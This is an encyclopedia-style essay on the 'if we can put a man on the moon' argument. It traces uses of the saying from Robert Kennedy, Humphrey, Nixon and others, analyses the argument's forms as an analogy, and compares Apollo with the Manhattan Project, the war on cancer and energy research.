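# The appeal to the moon: arguing from "if we can put a man on the moon"

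## The saying and the fallacy named after it

The appeal to the moon is the argument that because people landed on the moon, they can also solve a different problem, such as curing cancer, ending poverty, or getting a cable car running again. It usually comes as a saying that begins "if we can put a man on the moon". Bo Bennett, who wrote a book-length guide to logical fallacies (common patterns of bad reasoning), lists it as one. The conclusion of a bad argument can still be true, as it was in one use of the saying from 1966.

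In March of that year, three US senators travelled to California's Central Valley to look into the condition of migrant farm workers. A 1935 federal law protected most American workers' right to bargain collectively (to negotiate pay and conditions through a union), but it excluded farm workers. The senators were considering a bill to include them, listed as S. 1866 in the Senate Subcommittee on Migratory Labor's hearing record, *Amending Migratory Labor Laws*. One witness objected that nobody could devise a system for doing this. Senator Robert F. Kennedy replied that a country able to reach the moon by the end of the decade ought to manage "such a simple problem for farm workers" after thirty years of talk.

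The *Los Angeles Times* printed the exchange on 16 March 1966, and bapopik (2006) later shared it on the American Dialect Society's mailing list in *I we/they can put a man on the moon*. The senators held hearings in Sacramento, Visalia and Delano from 14 to 16 March, according to *U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Migratory Labor Hearing in Delano*, a history page from California State University, Northridge. Kennedy therefore probably made the remark at one of the first two stops. The moon landing was more than three years away, so he was arguing from a plan that might still fail.

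At the last session, in Delano, Kennedy made much the same case without mentioning the moon. Martin Zinovich, a local grape grower, told the senators that the workers had no interest in a union. Kennedy challenged him to let them vote, and Zinovich doubted that anyone could set up the machinery for a vote. "It can be done", Kennedy answered, and he named California's two senators and its governor as the people who could do it, as Meister (1966) reported in *Catholic Bishops Back Farm Workers*. This argument is much better than the one about the moon because it identifies people with the power to bring about the result.

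Kennedy turned out to be right. The state, rather than Congress, devised a system nine years after the witness told him that nobody could. By April 1966 the two largest growers in the region had agreed to hold union elections. Two years later, in his *Address to Migrant Workers in Support of Cesar Chavez* (1968), from RFK Human Rights, Kennedy congratulated the workers on winning on ranch after ranch "without proper protection from federal law". A state bill failed in 1974 because Governor Ronald Reagan opposed it. His successor, Jerry Brown, negotiated a deal between the growers, Cesar Chavez's United Farm Workers and a rival union, the Teamsters. Brown signed the Agricultural Labor Relations Act on 5 June 1975, according to CSUN's *The Agricultural Labor Relations Act of 1975*. The state modelled the act on the federal law, according to the Agricultural Labor Relations Board's *Who We Are*.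 Workers cast the first ballots that September at an asparagus field near Watsonville.

Kennedy's conclusion came true, but his premise about the moon gave it almost no support. It came true because a new governor took office and the growers, after years of strikes and picket-line violence in which two men died, wanted peace badly enough to bargain.

The word "simple" proved less accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Farm Union Law Brings Peace but Not Many Elections*, a review ten years later, counted 419 elections by February 1976, when the Agricultural Labor Relations Board ran out of money. In the year to June 1985, only 31 farms held elections. The fields were more peaceful, but Roger Mahony, the board's first chairman, estimated that only about 10% of the state's farm workers had been directly involved with the law. Congress never extended the federal act to farm workers, and the board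 still describes them as outside it.

### From Apollo to a cable car

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy pledged that the United States would land a man on the moon and return him safely by the end of the decade. Much of what the Apollo programme needed to do this did not yet exist, as Borenstein (2009) recalls in *40 years later, moon still giant leap for mankind*. Nobody had designed the rockets, docked two spacecraft or walked in space. Chris Kraft, who ran Mission Control, heard the speech and thought the president was crazy. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, and five more crews followed, the last in 1972. Apollo cost $25.4 billion, or nearly $150 billion in 2009 money. Because NASA met a public deadline for a goal that experts had thought close to hopeless, Apollo is an obvious example to cite when criticising failures elsewhere.

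Speakers sometimes cite the Manhattan Project instead of Apollo. This American-led programme to build the first atomic bombs began in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. "If we could build the bomb in three years, we can do X" is the same argument, and the name "appeal to the moon" covers it too.

The saying was in political use before Armstrong landed on the moon. In the summer of 1968 Hubert Humphrey, then vice president and running for president, made a pun on it in a speech about getting rid of the ghettos. If the country could put a man on the moon, he said, "then we can put a man on his feet here on earth". In May 1971 the economic columnist Eliot Janeway claimed, in a newspaper column that bapopik also collected, that the aerospace industry's scientists could solve technological problems on earth, given that they could put a man on the moon. Janeway's argument is much stronger than Humphrey's,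 though not necessarily good, because it involves the same people doing two technical jobs, while Humphrey relied on a pun to connect rockets to urban poverty.

Lyndon Johnson credited the moon programme with the passage of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, and forty other measures. He said people reasoned that if the government could send a man to the moon, it could surely "do something for grandma with Medicare". The quotation is third-hand. *The Sputnik Fallacy*, a PJ Media blog post, takes it from the commentator Rich Lowry, who drew on Walter McDougall's history of the space age. The dates also make Johnson's causal claim doubtful, since he signed Medicare in July 1965, before Apollo had flown a crew. The quotation is better evidence of how his administration liked to think about the programme. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, believed that the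 agency had found a way of managing large systems that others could copy widely, and he told Johnson in a letter that space was part of building the Great Society, Johnson's programme of social reform.

By the fortieth anniversary of the landing, the saying had become a stock complaint that could end with almost any grievance, and Borenstein quoted it without an ending: "If we can send a man to the moon, why can't we ..." In April 2006 Jessica Lappin, a member of the New York City Council, complained about the city's delay in reopening the Roosevelt Island tram, a cable car over the East River. She said that if we could put a man on the moon, we could safely operate the tram. A reader signing himself "Neal Armstrong" asked someone to tell her that it wasn't that easy. Lappin's conclusion was hardly in doubt, but the city's own record of running the tram was far better evidence for it than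 anything NASA had done.

### Bennett's entry

Lappin, Humphrey and Kennedy were all arguing by analogy, which means carrying a conclusion over from one case to another. The *source case* is the known case that the speaker argues from, here the moon landing. The *target case* is the one the speaker argues about, such as the tram or the farm workers. A *weak analogy* is one whose two cases differ in ways that matter for the conclusion. Other differences, such as a union ballot looking nothing like a Saturn rocket, don't weaken the argument. Kennedy's analogy is weak because growers with political influence were fighting his proposal, while Apollo's engineers faced mostly physical obstacles.

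Bennett puts the appeal to the moon in this family. In Logically Fallacious' *Appeal to the Moon*, his online entry for it, he calls it "a specific form of the weak analogy" and supplies a mock-Latin name, *argumentum ad lunam*. His description is a little tangled. The fallacy, on his wording, lies in offering the saying "as evidence for the argument", but the saying is the argument, so it sounds as if it were holding itself up. The logical form he gives is clearer:

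> If we can put a man on the moon, we can X.

In Bennett's first example, X is "cure all forms of cancer". Richard Nixon's staff made a similar comparison when they called the war on cancer that Nixon declared in 1971 "a moon shot for cancer". Bennett argues that because people managed a moon landing, which seems virtually impossible, the speaker wrongly infers that they can manage any virtually impossible task. He adds that "mere possibility is not the same as probability". On his reading, people who use the saying are claiming that a cure is probable, not just possible.

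That reading seems right for most speeches, since a speaker trying to rally a crowd usually means more than that success is possible. But Bennett may be conceding too much when he accepts the claim of possibility. The landing proved that landing on the moon was possible, but it produced no evidence about whether every form of cancer can be cured, which depends on the biology of cancer. The landing does give us a reason to be wary when experts doubt that something can be done, since experts had doubted the landing and were wrong.

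In his second example, a joke, a hopeful suitor argues that if NASA can put a man on the moon, "you can certainly sleep with ...". Bennett calls this an even worse analogy because NASA's accomplishments are independent of our personal ones. The joke usefully removes the word "we", which in the serious versions covers both the engineers who built the Saturn rocket and whoever would have to do the new job. A listener can easily miss that these are different people.

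Bennett closes by advising readers to believe in the possible but not to count on it "unless it is probable". In a final note on sources, he writes that the fallacy is common on the Internet and that "No academic sources could be found." But scholars, including the political scientist John Logsdon and the economist Richard Nelson, had studied the argument under other names since 1970.

### Going to the moon again

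Bennett writes that the argument works in one case, when it is used to argue that people can land on the moon again. They did it in 1969, so "we can do it today". The analogy could hardly be stronger, because the source and target cases are nearly the same.

NASA is testing this with Artemis, its programme for returning people to the moon. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the moon and back on Artemis II, the programme's first crewed flight, without landing. NASA plans a docking test in Earth orbit for 2027 and is aiming for a landing in 2028. In early 2026 it moved the landing from the third Artemis mission to the fourth, according to The Planetary Society's *Artemis, NASA's Moon landing program*. The schedule depends on new spacesuits and a tested and certified lander, which SpaceX and Blue Origin are each developing, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning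 for Artemis III* (2026). In late October NASA had still not picked a lander and was waiting for tests to show which was the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

Whether the exception is sound depends on what "can" means. The 1969 landing proves that people can get to the moon and back, and it is an excellent reason to expect that a rich country that keeps trying will do it again. But at the end of 2026 NASA could not land anyone on the moon "today", or this year, because it had no lander ready.

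In *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, Isaacman (2026) compared NASA's current position with that of October 1968, when the first crewed Apollo flight had just splashed down and the landing was nine months away. Today's engineers have far more technology than those of 1968, and experience beyond low Earth orbit that their predecessors lacked, yet he expects the race with China to be "much closer than it ever needed to be". He blames "institutional inertia, misplaced priorities, and decades of decisions", some of them NASA's own. Isaacman was promoting his reforms, so his account of the causes deserves some caution. He also granted that Apollo had "extraordinary national resources" behind it, a large difference between two programs with the same destination. If NASA keeps to its schedule, the next landing will come 56 years after the last one.

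## The arguments behind the saying, premise by premise

In July 1969 people drew different conclusions from the moon landing. Former President Lyndon Johnson watched the launch at Cape Kennedy and told CBS that if industry, labour, government and scientists could "do a job like this there's just nothing we can't do". The next day President Nixon said the crew was carrying medals in honour of two dead Soviet cosmonauts. He hoped this would set an example, "that if men can reach the moon, men can reach agreement". NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1969* (2023), a day-by-day chronology, records both remarks. Later that month Sylvia Drew, a civil rights lawyer, cited the landing as evidence that the country did not really want to end hunger.

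"If we can put a man on the moon, we can do X" can express at least four arguments. One is that X may be possible, since people also called the moon landing impossible. Another is that we must be able to do X because reaching the moon was harder. A speaker may also mean that the organisation that got to the moon could do X, or that we could have done X and chose not to. These arguments need different premises, so a reply that refutes one can fail to refute the others.

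### What makes an analogy strong

Good and bad analogies share the same general form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), and nobody has found a rule that separates them by form alone.

Counting similarities is no way to judge an analogy, because a real similarity may have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. Textbooks add the rougher advice that a modest conclusion is easier to support than a bold one, and that an analogy is weaker the less we know about either case.

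Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposes two tests. In the source case, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected to the outcome the speaker wants to carry over. The target case must have no critical difference that would break this connection. Bartha's approach works neatly in geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the suggestion, a mathematician checks whether anything the proof about squares relies on is missing in three dimensions, regardless of how much a box looks like a rectangle.

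The equivalent for the moon landing is to ask why Apollo succeeded and whether those causes are present in the new case. The saying includes NASA's success but not the reasons for it, so a listener can't tell from the saying alone whether those reasons apply to X.

Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea is worth testing, and for that a fairly weak analogy can be enough. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, and he wondered whether it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, and he concluded, "Let the experiment be made."

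### Possibility

The most cautious version of the appeal to the moon runs like this:

1. Well-informed people doubted that anyone could land on the moon.
2. People landed on the moon.
3. So well-informed people who doubt that anyone can do X may be wrong too.

This is a good argument for a very small conclusion, since Apollo disproves only the belief that no huge project ever works. Chris Kraft wasn't the only doubter inside NASA. Robert Gilruth, who ran its first crewed programme, recalled in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999) that before the 1961 speech he told President Kennedy they could maybe go to the moon, but he wasn't sure.

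The argument becomes weaker when its conclusion is stretched from "possible" to "probable", which is Bennett's complaint, or to "anything", as in Johnson's remark. When news organisations polled opinion leaders in 1999 on the century's greatest events, the television presenter Maria Elena Salinas put the landing first and explained, "People always say: If we could land on the Moon, we can do anything". The argument then needs the premise that X resembles the moon landing in whatever made the landing achievable. That premise is usually false, or at least undefended. The laws of physics had always allowed a trip to the moon, and the open questions were about engineering, money and time. Those laws may not allow a perpetual motion machine.

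The argument also has a selection effect, since the speaker chose the moon landing as an example because it worked. The invented numbers below show how much this matters.

Suppose a country attempts 20 ambitious projects whose results don't affect one another. In a pessimistic world, each project has a 10% chance of success. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the country has about an 88% chance of at least one success that its politicians can later cite. In an optimistic world, each project has a 50% chance, and at least one success is almost certain.

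Politicians in both worlds will therefore usually have a triumph to mention. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over another, is 100% divided by 88%, or about 1.14. A ratio of 1 would mean the evidence favoured neither world. A listener who first thought the two worlds equally likely should now give the optimistic one a probability of about 53%.

If someone instead picked one of the 20 projects at random and it had succeeded, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and the listener's confidence in the optimistic world should rise from 50% to 83%. The full list would be even better evidence, since on average ten projects succeed in the optimistic world and only two in the pessimistic one. Even a hand-picked success counts against a very bleak view. If each project had a 1% chance of succeeding, the country would have only an 18% chance of having any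 success to cite.

David Threlfall's bet is a real example of the same distortion. A British betting shop had given him odds of a thousand to one that a man would land on another celestial body before 1971, and in July 1969 he collected $24,000, according to NASA's chronology. People heard about Threlfall because he won, so his story is a poor reason to bet on long shots.

Speakers also select the target case, choosing a problem for X because it is still unsolved, often after decades of work by capable people. Vaccinating children against polio, for example, wouldn't normally be used as X because we can already do it. So the saying tends to compare a great success with a stubborn failure, and there is good reason to expect the unsolved problem to be unusually hard.

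### The harder case

Robert Kennedy's remark about "such a simple problem for farm workers" was an argument from the harder case, which philosophers also call an *a fortiori* argument:

1. Landing on the moon was harder than X.
2. Whoever can do the harder thing can do the easier one.
3. So we can do X.

Difficulty consists of several separate demands, and a task can be easy in one respect and hard in another. The argument would be unanswerable if difficulty were a single quantity like weight, since someone who can lift 100 kilograms can also lift 50.

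A mission that looks easier than a crewed moon landing may be harder. Luna 15, a Soviet robot spacecraft that was in orbit during Apollo 11, is a good example. It was launched three days before Apollo 11, and Western observers thought it might be trying to bring back lunar soil first. A robot needs no air or food, and nobody dies if it crashes. But George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed flights, said at a briefing that landing, collecting samples and lifting off again by remote control was "more difficult than doing it with men in space". He thought the chances of success on a first attempt were relatively low. Mueller had an interest in favouring crewed flight, but events supported him. Armstrong took manual control to fly past a crater full of boulders, while Luna 15's signals stopped suddenly on 21 July and it brought nothing home.

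The differences are larger when the target case is a social problem. The table compares the landing with ending hunger in the United States, as people did at the time. The ratings in the last column are rough.

| Demand | Landing on the moon | Ending hunger in the United States | Which is harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment | A giant rocket, a lander, spacesuits | Very little | The moon |
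| Missing theory | Little | Little for distributing food, more for ending the poverty behind hunger | Hunger, in part |
| Chances to test | Four crewed Apollo flights before the landing | Officials can try a scheme in one county first | About equal |
| Human opposition | Many voters disliked the cost | Legislators, employers and local officials can each obstruct the work | Hunger |
| Clear finish | The crew comes home | New families fall into poverty every year | Hunger |

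The moon programme met several of these demands. Max Faget, who led engineering at NASA's Houston centre, said of the period before Kennedy's speech, "We knew what had to be done," but nobody had worked out how to do it in ten years. The engineers could also approach the landing in steps. Apollo 7 tested the spacecraft for as long as a moon trip would last, Apollo 8 took a crew into lunar orbit, Apollo 9 tried out the lander with people aboard, and Apollo 10 took the complete spacecraft to the moon without touching down. Kennedy had defined the goal so exactly that when the crew splashed down on 24 July 1969, everyone could see that NASA had met it.

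The argument is weak in Bennett's example of curing every form of cancer because the theory is incomplete, and researchers don't yet know everything that has to be done.

The argument from the harder case holds when the task already done was at least as demanding as the proposed one in every respect that matters. A team that has landed a crew on the moon and brought it back can, with the same equipment, fly a crew around the moon and bring it back, because the landing mission includes nearly everything the shorter trip needs. In other cases, people who call the moon landing "harder" usually mean that it was more impressive. The Stockholm newspaper *Expressen* noticed the problem two days after the landing, when it wrote that it was horrible to think the United States could handle huge technical problems so easily while social and political ones gave it far more trouble.

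### The method

In the third argument, the speaker is impressed by how NASA worked and wants to use the same approach elsewhere:

1. Apollo succeeded because of the way NASA organised it.
2. The main obstacles to X are ones that this kind of organisation can overcome.
3. Somebody can set up such an organisation for X and give it similar powers.
4. So we can do X in the same way.

This version comes closest to what Bartha asks for, because it includes a cause. In November 1968 the journal *Science* suggested that the space programme's most valuable spin-off might be "human rather than technological", meaning better knowledge of how to coordinate the many organisations needed for "great social undertakings". Roger Launius, then NASA's chief historian, quoted the passage in 1999 and remarked that the journal's editor probably didn't fully understand Apollo's management procedures. Launius described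 a system that put design, purchasing, testing, manufacturing, training and operations under central authority.

The claim that NASA's organisation mattered is plausible, although much of the testimony for it comes from NASA's managers. The claim about the obstacles to X is the most likely to fail. A programme office can order a contractor to redesign a valve, but an anti-poverty agency cannot order employers to hire, or a town council to accept new housing, unless a legislature gives it powers that legislatures rarely grant. The argument is strongest when X is also a technical job that one body can specify and pay for. How far the method applies beyond such jobs is a historical question, which Logsdon took up in 1970 in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*.

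### The reproach

On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 launched, Ralph Abernathy, Martin Luther King's successor as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led 25 poor families with mules and farm wagons to a field outside the Kennedy Space Center. Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, came out to meet him. Abernathy said that a fifth of the population lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care, and that the government should spend the space money on them. The protesters' signs included a complaint that NASA spent $12 a day feeding an astronaut when $8 would feed a child (Niiler 2019, *Why Civil Rights Activists Protested the Moon Landing*).

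Paine replied that NASA wouldn't push the button if cancelling the launch would solve these problems. He then rejected the argument from the harder case. Bartels's *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch* quotes a memo in which Paine wrote that he had called NASA's technical advances "child's play compared to the tremendously difficult human problems" that concerned Abernathy. But he also told Abernathy to treat Apollo as an encouraging sign of what Americans could do when they had vision, leadership, and enough money and competent people.

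It was a convenient answer for an administrator with a budget to protect, but he also conceded a good deal. Abernathy thought money and leadership were what the poor weren't getting, so the two men disagreed less than "child's play" suggests.

Drew's version, which Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead* reprints from *The New York Times*, was blunter. If America failed to end discrimination, hunger and malnutrition, she said, we must conclude that it was not committed to ending them. The landing "proves that we do what we want to do as a nation". Her reasoning, with the unstated step filled in, is:

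1. If the nation can do something and wants to, it does it.
2. The nation could have ended hunger.
3. It has not ended hunger.
4. So it did not want to.

The conclusion follows from the premises, unlike in most uses of the saying. The weak premise is that the nation could have done X. Achieving one goal doesn't show that the country could have achieved all its others, so anyone who makes the reproach has to show separately that X was achievable.

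Abernathy could do that for much of what he wanted. In April he had published a list of demands on the federal government, which he called "reasonable and attainable". *Statement by Dr. Ralph David Abernathy* (Abernathy, 1969) lists free food stamps for every family earning less than $3,000 a year, welfare payments that rose with the cost of living, and the withdrawal of government contracts from companies that practised racial discrimination, under an equal employment law already in force. None of this required a discovery. The food stamp scheme existed, and the government had recently cut the price of the stamps. The reproach is strong for demands like these, and it would have been nearly as strong without the moon landing. Apollo strengthened it by making it hard to plead that the country was too poor.

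The case is weaker for poverty as a whole. The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a society that could reach the moon couldn't give many of its people safety, health and good schooling. According to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* in Issues in Science and Technology, an important part of his answer was that nobody had strong know-how for such complex problems. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, contrasted great advances against disease with small progress in how we educate children. Plenty of people want better schools, and it is unfair to accuse them of not wanting them enough if nobody reliably knows how to produce them.

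NASA mixed up these two kinds of shortage in its response to the meeting, supplying technology to people whose most urgent demand was for food and income. Abernathy had asked for its technical staff to work on hunger. In the following years, its engineers adapted spacecraft sensors to measure air pollution and turned spacecraft insulation into walls and windows for public housing. The historian Neil Maher told Niiler that NASA's response was "more of an advertising effort".

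Drew's "we" also needs some care, because polls through most of the 1960s found that a majority of Americans didn't think Apollo was worth the cost. In June 1969, 56% of adults in a Harris poll opposed spending $4 billion a year on space. The country went to the moon because presidents and Congress kept paying for it, whether or not the public was enthusiastic. So the landing is mostly evidence of the will of the people who controlled the budget. This arguably helps Drew's case, because a commitment to end hunger wouldn't have needed majority support either.

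Fifty years later, her tone was milder but her view was the same. She told Smithsonian Magazine that the country had enough money in 1969 to go to the moon and help the poor, but "we just didn't have a desire to do both". Her example was Watts, a poor district of Los Angeles, which had one grocery store at the time of the 1965 uprising and still had one in 2019. Opening a second store would require no new science, but someone would have to find a way to keep it in business.

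## What Apollo and the Manhattan Project depended on, and how their imitators fared

Two days after the moon landing, Tom Wicker, a columnist at *The New York Times*, credited it to "concentration of effort and control". He wrote that the country might have similar success if it tackled "some useful earthly project" the same way. In the *Houston Chronicle*, Peter and Roscoe Drummond went further and took the flight as evidence "that anything man can think of he can do". Logsdon quoted both columns at the start of his January 1970 paper and asked whether Apollo offered a model for other projects. To answer that, he studied the weeks in 1961 when John F. Kennedy chose the moon, because a choice that depended on a rare mix of circumstances would be hard to repeat.

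### Logsdon's four conditions

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth on 12 April 1961. Two days later Kennedy asked his advisers where the United States could catch up, and got no clear answer. His budget director warned that a moon landing could cost more than $40 billion. The following week Fidel Castro's forces defeated an American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The day after the invasion collapsed, Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a memo asking for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win".

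Johnson had an answer within weeks because NASA and the armed forces had been studying moon landings for years. A NASA task force had concluded by February that a landing by 1967 was feasible. Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer, told Johnson that the country had "an excellent chance" of getting there first, since the Soviets would need a tenfold improvement in their rockets. In Logsdon's judgement, the engineers had to extend technology already under development or study, but didn't need a breakthrough.

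From this history he drew four conditions for making another decision like Kennedy's and carrying it out:

1. When leaders commit themselves, they know that the goal is very probably feasible.
2. Political debate has gone on long enough to show who supports the goal, who opposes it and how strong each side is.
3. A crisis or some other dramatic event makes it politically possible to act.
4. The people in power favour large government projects with distant payoffs, and they have the skill to choose the right moment.

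All four held in 1961. Politicians had been arguing about space for more than three years, and Dwight Eisenhower had refused to approve a landing just before he left office. Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs invasion created the crisis. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Logsdon that if the invasion had been a resounding success, the president "might have dawdled a little longer".

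Three of the four conditions are political. The concentrated control that impressed Wicker isn't on the list, because Logsdon was asking what allows a government to start such a project and keep paying for it. He agreed that this control was the essence of how Apollo worked, and he worried about what it could do to a democracy. The weakness of his list is that he derived it from one success, which can't show which of the four conditions a project could do without.

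Kennedy could expect a reliable answer because he had asked about controlling things. Logsdon thought that if Kennedy had asked about controlling human behaviour, the answer would have been much less precise and the risk of failure much higher. For Logsdon, the first condition therefore ruled out eliminating racial prejudice. He also pointed to Vietnam, where the United States didn't know how to get the result it wanted.

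Logsdon didn't exclude social problems altogether. He borrowed Alvin Weinberg's idea of a "technological fix", a piece of engineering that gets round a problem people think of as social or political. Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term in 1965, according to Johnston (2018). His candidates for such fixes included air pollution, water supply, food and transport, and Logsdon added parts of health, education and housing. By contrast, an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (1994) argued that Apollo's methods could not solve human problems "even at a hundred times the cost". Logsdon's view seems better. Engineers can't remove a neighbourhood's opposition to new housing, but a cheaper way of building will still produce more homes on the same budget.

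### Why medicine advanced faster than schooling

In *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Richard Nelson asked why a society that could reach the moon couldn't school its children well. His question is partly about the first condition. Feasibility is much easier to judge in some fields than in others, and Nelson spent decades trying to explain why. Money is part of the explanation, since drug companies see little profit in treating tropical diseases. But nobody knows how to meet some other needs, even though meeting them would be very profitable.

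His main explanation, in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), is that some fields lend themselves to experiments. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. They could do this because lime juice is a well-defined substance, so a captain who heard about the cure could copy it with little chance of error. Where people can run sharp tests like this and repeat them elsewhere, a science tends to grow up around the practice and suggest better things to test.

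Teaching methods that do well in a laboratory school have been hard to reproduce in other schools. Researchers can't describe exactly what the successful teacher did, pupils affect one another, and lasting results may take years to appear. Brain science produces more reliable findings, but they are too far removed from classroom practice for teachers to use in everyday lessons.

When Nelson revisited the argument of *The Moon and the Ghetto* in 2011, he named global warming as a prime example of a problem where technology was badly needed and hard to develop, so he wasn't simply dividing technical problems from social ones.

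He and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, had already turned the argument into three rules in a 2008 *Nature* article, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises. Research is likely to solve a social problem quickly if the technology itself produces most of the solution, if people can measure its effects without much dispute, and if researchers are improving a technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three conditions, and they work well even in a badly run health system because the protection comes mostly from the vaccine itself. No method of teaching reading comes close to meeting the conditions. The rules make Logsdon's first condition more useful because politicians can check them instead of relying only on experts' confidence.

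### The Manhattan Project as a test of the conditions

A Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), compares the two programmes with federal spending on energy research.

| Programme | Total cost in 2008 dollars | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
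| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

By this count, Apollo cost $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time, less than the $25.4 billion newspapers usually give. NASA has published both numbers. Stine thinks they probably differ because only some analysts include related projects, such as the Skylab space station.

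The Manhattan Project began with less certainty than Apollo. When Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did so that December, the month Roosevelt gave his final approval. In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project*, however, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues that physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by the summer of 1942 and that most of what remained was engineering.

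The budget supports him up to a point. The plants that made the bomb fuel, at Oak Ridge and Hanford, took about 80% of the money, and the research laboratory at Los Alamos took 4%. But a problem that takes little money to solve can still stop a project. Los Alamos had to develop implosion, a new technique for squeezing a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides with explosives. Without it, Hanford's plutonium would have been no use for a bomb. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, had also doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium without turning the whole country into a factory. The Manhattan Project therefore met Logsdon's first condition only halfway at best.

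The project's managers dealt with the uncertainty by paying for several routes at once. They produced two fuels, uranium and plutonium, both of which eventually worked, and built plants that separated uranium in different ways. Suppose each fuel had a 60% chance of working and the two chances were independent. The chance that at least one worked would then be 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The real gain from pursuing both was probably smaller, because they relied on the same physics and a mistake there would have ruined both.

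Parallel routes are expensive. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. Few public programmes would survive an overrun like that. This one did because hardly anyone in Congress knew about it except the leaders, who gave the War Department virtually unlimited funding in February 1944.

The Manhattan Project succeeded without meeting Logsdon's second condition at all. Apollo's supporters needed years of argument to learn how much backing they had, whereas Roosevelt could hide the bomb within a war the public already supported. A severe enough crisis seems able to make up for a lack of debate and some gaps in knowledge, but most problems that people compare to the bomb don't involve such a crisis.

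### The war on cancer

In his *State of the Union Address* (1971), on 22 January, Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer. He said it was time to fight the disease with the kind of effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon". He signed the National Cancer Act that December, and the Nixon Foundation's *The 1971 State of the Union* (2016) counts it as his biggest achievement in health.

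The political conditions were good. Campaigners had built support, the president was willing, and the cause had almost no opponents. The money came even without a sudden crisis. But Nixon lacked the first condition. Nobody in 1971 could have listed what had to be done to cure cancer, as Kennedy's engineers could list what they had to build. Researchers soon found that they were dealing with many different diseases, most of which resisted treatment. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012), the sequencing of cancer genomes began to make targeted therapies look practical only in the decade before 2012.

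The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Better treatment and earlier detection explain part of the fall, but much of it came from people giving up smoking. Progress has also been uneven in the way Nelson would expect. He noted that by 2002 doctors could cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer.

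Nixon's war on cancer failed as a promise that concentrated effort would conquer the disease, but it did much better as a way of paying for research. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks its bad name is undeserved, given how many cancers doctors can now treat and how much researchers learned. The campaign didn't settle how to spend the money. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) summarises Bhaven Sampat's work on a long quarrel over the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research at universities. Members of Congress and patients' lobbies tend to want programmes aimed at particular diseases, while many scientists reply that nobody can aim at a disease they don't understand.

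### Energy and climate

Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in 1973, and the Iranian revolution caused a second shortage at the end of the decade. President Jimmy Carter called the response "the moral equivalent of war". Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent an average of about $7 billion a year on energy research, in 2008 dollars. Apollo had averaged the same amount, but that was a larger share of the economy at the time.

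Its best-known product was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to back large fuel plants that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986. Stine blames falling energy prices, environmental problems, administrative trouble and the Reagan administration's lack of support.

Cheap oil could not have ruined Apollo, because NASA was the customer for its own rockets and didn't need them to make a profit. A new fuel has to win buyers away from the old one. Energy research also had several goals, which sometimes conflicted. The government wanted a variety of energy sources, profitable technologies, and less damage to the environment. Turning coal into liquid fuel adds to the variety but makes it harder to reduce environmental damage.

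The 1970s programme had a crisis and a committed president, so it met Logsdon's third and fourth conditions for a while. Then the price of oil fell, Carter lost office, and the budget was cut. Funding for the bomb and the moon landing had also risen and fallen quickly, but the builders had finished or very nearly finished by the time it ran out. Logsdon wrote his conditions for the moment of decision, but a problem that takes forty years to solve needs something like them to hold for most of that time.

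Climate change is one of these long problems. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, call proposals for a climate Manhattan Project "wrongheaded", although they want governments to spend heavily on new technology. Power companies, car makers and dairy farmers around the world all have to adopt cleaner equipment, and most already have equipment that works. New technologies are usually expensive and unreliable at first, and improve as people use them. The three economists therefore want a carbon price and public support for early buyers, as well as research.

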